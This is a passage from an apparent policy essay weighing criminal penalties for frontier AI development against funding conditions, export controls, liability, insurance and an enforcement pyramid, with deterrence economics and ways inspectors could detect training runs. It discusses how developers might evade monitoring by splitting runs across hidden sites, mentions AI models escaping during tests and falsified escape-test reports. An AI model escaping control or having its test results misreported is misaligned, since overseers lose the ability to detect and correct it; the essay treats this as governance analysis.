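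An executive order of May 2025 went further but still relied on funding. It ended federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and certain other countries, and paused support for it in the United States until officials wrote a new policy. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its grant and all federal life-science funding for up to five years. For research without federal money, the order directed officials to develop a strategy and to propose new laws where the government lacked authority.

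Grant conditions can be powerful where scientists depend on state funding. In January 2025 the US health department barred EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had paid for coronavirus research in Wuhan, from federal funding for five years for failing to supervise and report the work properly. For an organisation that relied largely on federal grants, this was close to the "corporate death penalty" in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and no prosecutor had to prove recklessness. But the ban came years after the experiments. The NIH had let EcoHealth's Wuhan project continue during the 2014 pause because it decided that the pause did not cover the project.

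Rules attached to government funding can miss research paid for with other money. In October 2022 researchers at Boston University reported that they had combined parts of two strains of the coronavirus, and that the result killed 80 per cent of infected laboratory mice. The original strain had killed every mouse infected with it. The NIH complained that the university should have told it about the experiment in advance. The university replied that it did not have to, because it had paid for the experiment itself.

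Criminal penalties cover only small parts of this field. A scientist who works without registering on a virus from the government's list of dangerous agents faces up to five years in prison, as described earlier, and in 2021 officials added certain hybrids of the SARS and Covid viruses to the list. In 2023 Florida banned research that enhances potential pandemic pathogens. The ban itself sets no prison term, but a general clause in the state's public-health law makes violations a minor offence punishable by up to 60 days in jail. That is about a hundredth of the 20 years proposed for AI, even though the banned research might start a pandemic.

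Funding conditions would do much less to restrain AI. The leading laboratories raise their money from investors and customers, so a government cannot stop a training run by withdrawing a grant. This is a reason for binding rules on AI, but not necessarily criminal ones, since a regulator can also bind a private company.

### Encryption

Under American weapons-export rules in the early 1990s, wilfully exporting strong encryption software without a licence carried up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Putting a program on the internet could count as exporting it. The rules, which Daniel Bernstein later challenged, were meant to keep foreign governments and criminals from hiding their messages.

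In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The investigation was unpleasant and expensive for Zimmermann, but it did not remove the copies from circulation.

The rules also treated paper differently from disks. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook containing encryption code, but not a floppy disk containing the same code. Zimmermann's supporters openly used this difference by printing the program's code in books, shipping the books to Europe and having volunteers scan the pages.

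American companies suffered more than foreign programmers did. The companies often had to limit products for general sale abroad to 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher broke such a key in eight days with ordinary university computers. A 128-bit key, available inside the United States, has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values. Foreign customers therefore had reason to buy from non-American suppliers, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

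The Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption out of the weapons export rules in 1996 and removed most of the remaining restrictions in 2000. By then online shops and banks needed strong encryption, the software industry was losing sales, and courts had begun to rule against the controls. The controls also did little to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands, because foreign companies were already selling it.

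Export law continued to work better for physical equipment. In 2003 a jury in Maryland convicted two men of conspiring to export military encryption devices to China. The men had tried to buy the devices, which the government controlled closely, from the manufacturer, which alerted customs officers. Nobody can download such a device, and the manufacturer knew who was asking for it.

AI resembles both cases. Chips are physical goods from a few suppliers, whereas algorithms and published weights spread like Zimmermann's program. The Biden administration recognised this difference in January 2025, when it required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later.

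### What few prosecutions can mean

Few of these laws have sent a scientist to prison for research. That may be because the laws deterred people, as supporters of an AI ban may conclude, but the authorities may also have missed violations, or hardly anyone may have wanted to do the forbidden work.

Suppose a country has banned an experiment for 30 years, each violation has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered, and no one has been prosecuted. If five laboratories had broken the law, there would be a 59 per cent chance that none had been discovered. With 50 laboratories, the chance would be only about 0.5 per cent. The lack of prosecutions therefore makes widespread violation unlikely, but it is only weak evidence against a few secret projects. Those few matter most for a technology where a single secret project could be catastrophic.

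Demand for the restricted work also differs between fields. Very few scientists want to clone a person or possess smallpox, so a ban on either stops few people. Many companies and governments wanted strong encryption, and the controls on it were relaxed. Demand for advanced AI is much stronger than demand for encryption was in the 1990s, so a good record for the smallpox law is weak evidence that an AI law would work.

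### Conditions that helped, and whether AI meets them

The more successful restrictions had several advantages in common. None had all of them in full, and encryption had hardly any:

| Condition | Where it helped | Where it was missing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A recognisable object** | Nuclear material, or an embryo with a recorded age | Encryption code, which looks like any other text | Partly: a large data centre is visible, but a dangerous ability may not be |
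| **Scarce materials** | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Software that anyone could copy | Partly: training needs advanced chips, but copying weights does not |
| **Professional agreement** | The 14-day limit and the refusal to clone people | Encryption, where many experts openly resisted | No |
| **A licensed path for legitimate work** | British embryo research and registered work on pathogens | Germany's ban on using embryos for research | Not yet at federal level in the United States |
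| **International parallels** | The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons | Encryption, which foreign companies went on selling | No |

Scarce materials helped governments control nuclear research, but scarcity is the advantage they are most likely to lose with AI. One company in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only one Dutch company supplies, so governments can monitor the supply of chips more easily than software. However, developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given ability, while plutonium has not become less necessary for nuclear weapons. A law that relies on scarce chips may therefore be effective only in its early years.

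AI researchers also disagree about the danger itself. Some expect superintelligence to cause extinction, and others consider the idea fanciful. Flu researchers argued about the value of their experiments, but all accepted that a pandemic virus could escape and kill people. The 14-day limit held partly because scientists were willing to report colleagues who broke it and journals would not have published the results. An AI company can profit from a forbidden model without publishing anything, and many of its employees may believe the ban is a mistake.

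A legislature can help meet the last two conditions. It can create a licensing authority on its own, and it can make a national ban depend on similar laws abroad, though this lets any other government delay the ban. It can also criminalise conduct that already meets more of the conditions, such as unlicensed training runs in large data centres, which involve a visible object and scarce equipment, as in nuclear law. If the offence were publishing an algorithm, which involves neither, prosecutors would face the same problems they had with Zimmermann.

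## Whether prison terms would reduce the danger

Prison terms can reduce the danger from AI only if they change what developers do before a catastrophe. Few of the laws on earlier technologies led to prosecutions, so they provide little evidence of this. Economists and criminologists have studied the effect of punishment more directly, but mostly for crimes that have little in common with training a model.

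### When money is not enough

A fine moves money from the offender to the state, whereas a prison sentence costs the state money and takes years of the prisoner's life. In *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, the economist Steven Shavell (1985) therefore sees a role for prison mainly when the fine needed to deter someone exceeds what that person owns. The fine must be larger when the offender expects to gain more or is more likely to escape punishment.

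Suppose a laboratory worth $10 billion could spend $50 million on containment, which would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 1,000. On average, this would save the world $1 billion. But the laboratory can never pay more than the $10 billion it owns, so the containment is worth only $10 million to it, and it would save money by skipping the work.

Threatening an AI company's chief executive with prison after a disaster would add very little deterrence. Suppose she thinks a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and would give her a 90 per cent chance of a 20-year sentence. Her expected punishment is about 16 hours in prison, or zero if the disaster would leave no courts to sentence her. Executives who think their models are safe are the most likely to go ahead, and they have the least reason to fear a penalty that depends on harm. A penalty for skipping containment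 measures would apply whatever she believed about the model.

That penalty could still be a fine. To make skipping the work unprofitable, the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it must exceed $50 million. If that chance is 60 per cent, a fine of $84 million is enough. If it is 0.5 per cent, the fine must exceed $10 billion, which is everything the laboratory owns. But prison is also a weak threat at those odds, since a 0.5 per cent chance of serving 20 years is an expected sentence of about five weeks.

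Shavell's argument is stronger when the gain is larger. If an illegal training run would earn $2 billion and has a 10 per cent chance of being punished, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion to deter it, twice what the laboratory owns. A 20-year sentence at the same odds would still mean an expected two years in prison.

Shavell (1987), in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, argues that because prison is so costly, a good system should rarely need to use it. If courts had perfect information, they would never imprison anyone, because everyone who could be deterred would obey. Few convictions would therefore not show that a criminal law on AI research had failed.

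### Likelihood and length

A simple model of deterrence multiplies two numbers:

**expected punishment = probability of conviction × length of sentence**

A 20-year sentence with a 5 per cent chance of conviction gives one expected year in prison. A two-year sentence with a 60 per cent chance gives 1.2 years, so the law with the shorter sentence is the stronger deterrent. The difference grows if people care less about the distant future. If each year of a sentence matters 10 per cent less to the offender than the year before, the 20-year sentence counts as 8.8 years and the two-year sentence as 1.9, which reduces the expected punishments to 0.44 and 1.14 years.

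Catching offenders is expensive, but a legislature can lengthen a sentence on paper for almost nothing. The model therefore implies that a government could save money by catching very few offenders and punishing them extremely severely. In *Criminal choice, nonmonetary sanctions and marginal deterrence*, Wilde describes this as a conundrum that has troubled economists since Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime.

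Very long sentences can also weaken marginal deterrence, the incentive not to commit a worse crime. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets the same 20-year maximum for fine-tuning an advanced model during the pause and for deploying a superintelligence. A judge could give a shorter sentence for fine-tuning, but a much lower maximum for that offence would give a developer who had already broken the pause more reason to stop there.

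In practice, people seem to respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its length. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes more precisely that the chance of getting caught matters more than the severity of what follows. He finds five studies of the threat of prison convincing:

| Threat | How researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Jail for not paying a court-ordered fine** | A randomised trial of ways to make people pay | The imminent threat of even a short jail term greatly increased payment |
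| **25 years or more for a third serious crime in California** | Compared people with two qualifying convictions with similar people who had narrowly avoided a second | Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group facing the long sentence |
| **Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia** | Compared adults with juveniles, and Richmond with similar cities | No apparent effect |
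| **Adult penalties from age 18 in Florida** | Looked for a sudden fall in offending at 18 | Any fall was too small to distinguish from zero |
| **Adult penalties for young men across the United States** | Surveyed their expectations and behaviour around the age of majority | They thought jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points more likely, but there was no convincing change in behaviour |

These results suggest that lengthening an already long sentence adds little. The Californian law had some effect, but the researchers calculated that its cost probably far exceeded its benefit. The trial on unpaid fines is the closest to a criminal backstop for AI, because people knew they would very probably go to jail if they kept defying a court. It also shows that the consequence must be unpleasant as well as likely.

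Visible enforcement can prevent crimes. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled their patrols at high-crime places, and crime-related calls fell by 6 to 13 per cent. When the German occupiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud changed less. AI offences would resemble fraud more than robbery, so inspectors who can read a laboratory's logs would probably deter them more than police patrols would.

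The speed of punishment may matter too. A review by the research company NSI (2024) ranks speed behind likelihood and ahead of severity. A trial in which experts disagree about an AI model could take years, whereas a regulator can order a company to stop the same day.

Most of this research concerns street crime, and executives may react differently. Nagin notes that people who are arrested can lose their reputation, friends and career whatever sentence follows. A chief executive has a great deal to lose in this way, which may make her easier to deter than a car thief. But much of the deterrence could then come from the prospect of arrest, and it might matter less whether the prison term is two years or 20.

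The evidence on companies is weaker. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) combined experiments, before-and-after comparisons and statistical studies of laws, punishments and regulation. Of its 25 average effects, 16 pointed towards less crime, but only four were statistically significant, and none of those four was for punishment alone. In 11 results on individuals, for example, the average correlation between punishment and obeying the law was 0.029, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

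Most of those averages came from fewer than ten studies, and the less rigorous studies tended to find stronger deterrence. The research also covered many sanctions and offences, so it cannot show how much a long prison term would deter the head of an AI company. Even so, it gives supporters of such terms no solid evidence that sanctions deter offences.

Combining several measures worked more consistently. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, analysed 80 effects from 58 studies and found that such combinations reduced offending by both individuals and companies. Regular inspections with some co-operation or education also looked promising, though the results varied. A policy essay on the study, *In Search of Donald Campbell*, accepts these findings and attributes much of the benefit of inspections to better detection.

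Prison can also prevent crime by physically removing offenders. Shavell points out in *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* that this can be worthwhile even when the chance of punishment is too low to deter people. Removing one AI researcher would normally achieve little because the company would hire another, but removing one of the most skilled might matter more. Scher and colleagues cite the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated that there are fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. Banning such a person from the industry would cost much less than imprisoning them, but might not stop them from working secretly.

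### What investigators could find

Training a large model leaves a lot of physical evidence. The run of 10^25 operations described earlier would occupy 10,000 H100 chips for about a month. With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw roughly 14 megawatts, more power than 10,000 American homes use. The run would also need people to sell the chips, supply the electricity and maintain the building, any of whom could tell the authorities.

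Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. They could monitor the Taiwanese and Dutch companies mentioned earlier, as well as the two or three companies that make most of the specialised memory used in AI chips. Governments would also have to find the chips already in use, through purchase records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. China's own chip industry would make chips harder for other countries to track.

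Inspectors inside a data centre would have to distinguish training from running a finished model. Training with 2025 methods needed much faster connections between chips than running a model did, so network traffic would be a useful clue. Inspectors could also measure power and heat, or repeat some of the declared work to see whether they got the same result. Scher and colleagues think remote monitoring is not yet secure enough, so inspectors would initially need physical access.

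A developer could try to hide a large run by dividing it among small sites. The treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so the developer could split 10,000 chips into 625 such groups. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version of the proposal from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, partly closes this gap by counting chips that work together over a network as one group. The developer would also still have to buy thousands of chips without attracting attention.

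Research on algorithms is much harder to detect because much of it needs very few chips. Even finding the researchers may not be enough, because it is difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work, as one of the treaty's drafters acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025).

The following table shows how much this could matter. The chances of conviction are invented, and the last column gives the sentence needed to produce the same 1.2 expected years in prison as in the earlier example:

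| Conduct | Main evidence | Chance of conviction | Sentence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large training run without a licence** | Chips, electricity and staff | 60% | 2 years |
| **Falsifying a required test** | Logs and colleagues | 30% | 4 years |
| **Training run divided among hidden sites** | Purchase records and network traffic | 10% | 12 years |
| **Algorithm research by three people** | Notes, messages or an informer | 1% | 120 years |

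No fair court would impose 120 years in prison for working on an algorithm, so longer sentences cannot make up for such poor detection. But people also obey the law for reasons other than fear of prison. Scher and colleagues think most researchers want to be law-abiding and employed, and suggest that governments start by restricting publication and funding. Severe sentences are unnecessary for researchers who would obey any law and may not deter those who expect to go undetected.

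Monitoring is also becoming harder. The draft treaty relies mainly on detecting new training, but a trained AI system can do research on chips the rules allow. In 2025 the drafters thought existing systems were probably not capable enough for this to matter much. AI systems now do more of the research that produces their successors, so inspectors would also have to examine what trained models are doing.

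### What the threat could make worse

A criminal law could prevent some accidents but lead companies to hide others. Suppose AI companies have 100 escapes a year and report 70 of them. If the threat of prison cuts escapes to 80 but companies then report only 30 per cent, the number of unreported escapes rises from 30 to 56. Regulators would know less about the technology even though it had become somewhat safer.

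A case from medicine shows why people might stop reporting errors. In 2017 a nurse in Tennessee, RaDonda Vaught, gave a patient the wrong drug, and the patient died. Vaught promptly admitted the mistake, but in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. She received three years' probation, and many nurses said the case would make their colleagues less willing to report errors.

Immunity could restore the incentive to report. The US Justice Department offers it to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses. After the department made immunity automatic in 1993 for companies that came forward before an investigation, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. But cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will confess first. An AI laboratory acting alone has no accomplice that might do so, so the law should also offer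 immunity to individual employees.

The immunity would need limits, because otherwise a company could take any risk and avoid punishment by filing a report. A legislature could restrict it to unintended escapes that the company reports within, say, three days, and exclude anyone who had defied an order or falsified a test. The company would still have to pay for the damage and fix the cause.

The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers more broadly. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers and their families, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and requires governments to offer asylum. It also gives researchers a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident. Researchers who feared prison for such a discovery might conceal it or pass it on privately.

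The people most worried about safety might also leave. The day after an Italian court convicted the L'Aquila scientists in 2012, the physicist Luciano Maiani resigned as head of the country's commission on major risks because he thought it could no longer work properly. A safety researcher at an AI company might refuse to sign a risk assessment, leaving the job to somebody less careful. Limiting the offence to people with the authority to stop a project would reduce this problem, but might not reassure researchers who do not trust prosecutors to respect the limit.

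Developers could also move abroad. Countries normally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China or the United Arab Emirates. Congress could apply the offence to Americans wherever they worked, as it does for nuclear weapons, but prosecutors would still have to get them into custody. Data centres are harder to move than staff, but a company can rent computing power abroad.

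Even if nobody moved abroad, foreign competitors could continue. Thierer thinks bans and pauses are largely futile because many countries would not give up AI abilities that their adversaries were developing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They see this as a reason for a treaty, since a country that stopped alone would still be in danger from a superintelligence built elsewhere.

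The draft treaty would require each country to have an agency that penalises forbidden research, and to pass any laws the agency needed. The penalties would have to be proportionate to the violation and severe enough to deter. These two requirements conflict when detection is very unlikely, as the 120-year sentence shows. Countries could also agree to extradite suspects or prosecute them at home, as they did for aircraft hijackers in a 1970 convention.

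Parallel laws would help only if governments enforced them against their own laboratories. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, every member of an executive council must consent to an inspection of a suspected site. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection at home. The version on the book's website requires only a majority of 15 members. It also presumes that anyone who trains a model illegally is trying to build superintelligence. That presumption might simplify disputes between governments, but a criminal court could not fairly apply it to a hospital group that had trained a model to read scans.

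Prosecutors could charge a government's critics and spare its friends. In the United States, the president appoints the Attorney General, and under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) a defendant who alleges selective prosecution must produce evidence that prosecutors did not charge similar people. There are only a handful of leading laboratories, and each could argue that its rivals' cases were different. Precise rules would leave prosecutors less room for favouritism, and an independent regulator could publish every case it referred to them, so the public could see which ones they declined.

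### What each alternative would add

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would rely more on civil lawsuits. Slabe reports that Weil supports strict civil liability for frontier AI development, which he compares to keeping wild animals. Strict liability alone has the weakness Shavell identified, which is that a developer cannot pay more than it owns.

Weil proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's loss. Suppose a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which is an average loss of $1 billion. It also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind. If a court added $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer would face an average of $1 billion in punitive damages, equal to the average loss from the disaster.

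This approach has two main problems. First, the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident had caused $10 million of damage, the extra $10 billion would be a thousand times that amount. Second, the approach fails if the disaster comes without a smaller accident first.

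Compulsory insurance would secure money for losses before an accident and give insurers a reason to inspect laboratories. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of private cover for each site and share further losses up to a total of about $16 billion. That $16 billion would cover only 1.6 per cent of a $1 trillion AI disaster. An insurer whose liability stops at $500 million would lose the same amount whether an accident cost $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference.

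A developer that obeys licences and shutdown orders does not need to be threatened with prison. If a developer disobeys, a regulator could cut off its computing power or fine it daily. But a fine of $1 million a day would total only $90 million after 90 days, which would not deter a developer from finishing a training run worth $2 billion.

If a regulator obtains an injunction and an executive defies it, a judge can generally already jail her for contempt until she obeys. A new offence of defying the regulator would therefore add less than it first appears to. Its main advantages are that it would apply before the regulator had gone to court and could punish defiance that was secret or had already ended. Banking law offers a precedent. Slabe notes that Congress has made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and that this offence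 was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024.

Governments can also pay people to do something safer. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI researchers who lose their jobs under a treaty. This would be expensive, since some AI researchers earn millions of dollars a year, but unlike a prison sentence, it would give them a reason to identify themselves.

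### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American law professor Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, proposed combining mild and severe measures in an enforcement pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base because regulators should use it most often. The levels above it are, in ascending order, warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and licence revocation. The regulator moves up if a company refuses to co-operate and back down once the company co-operates.

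Ayres and Braithwaite argued that regulators who punish every mistake lose the good will of companies that want to obey, while companies that don't will exploit regulators who only persuade. They proposed a pyramid of measures, with persuasion at the bottom and the most severe penalties at the top. Companies have more reason to co-operate when the regulator tries persuasion if they believe it will use the severe penalties. Schell-Busey and colleagues think their results on mixed measures fit this approach, though they did not test the pyramid.

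Suppose a licensed AI developer must test 1,000 times whether its model can escape before it continues training. It reports two escapes, but an inspector finds twelve in the logs. The regulator could respond as follows:

1. **An honest mistake:** The inspector explains the error, and the developer corrects the report and repeats the tests.
2. **Carelessness:** The regulator issues a warning and makes the developer pay for an independent tester.
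3. **A deliberate omission:** The regulator imposes a large civil penalty and refers the people who falsified the report to prosecutors. Lying to a federal agency can already carry up to five years in prison.
4. **Defiance of an order to stop training:** The regulator revokes the licence and has the computing power cut off. Prosecutors charge the managers who knew of the order and kept the run going.

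In this version, the heaviest penalties include prison for defying the regulator as well as loss of the licence, because revoking a licence alone has little effect on a developer that ignores the regulator.

The main difficulty is time. Ayres and Braithwaite's approach works best when a regulator can learn from repeated, fairly small violations. A developer with 10,000 chips could finish its run in 29 days, before the deadline for replying to an ordinary warning letter. The regulator should therefore order a temporary halt as soon as it finds the ten missing escapes, whatever the explanation. It can decide afterwards whether anyone deserves punishment.

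If the developer defied that order, prosecutors could win a conviction without proving anything about the model. A maximum sentence of a few years could then deter more than a 20-year maximum for an offence that required such proof.

The pyramid does not work on a developer that never applies for a licence, because the regulator does not know whom to persuade. Finding that developer may require search warrants, undercover officers and informers who want a lighter sentence. Governments normally reserve such methods for suspected crimes.
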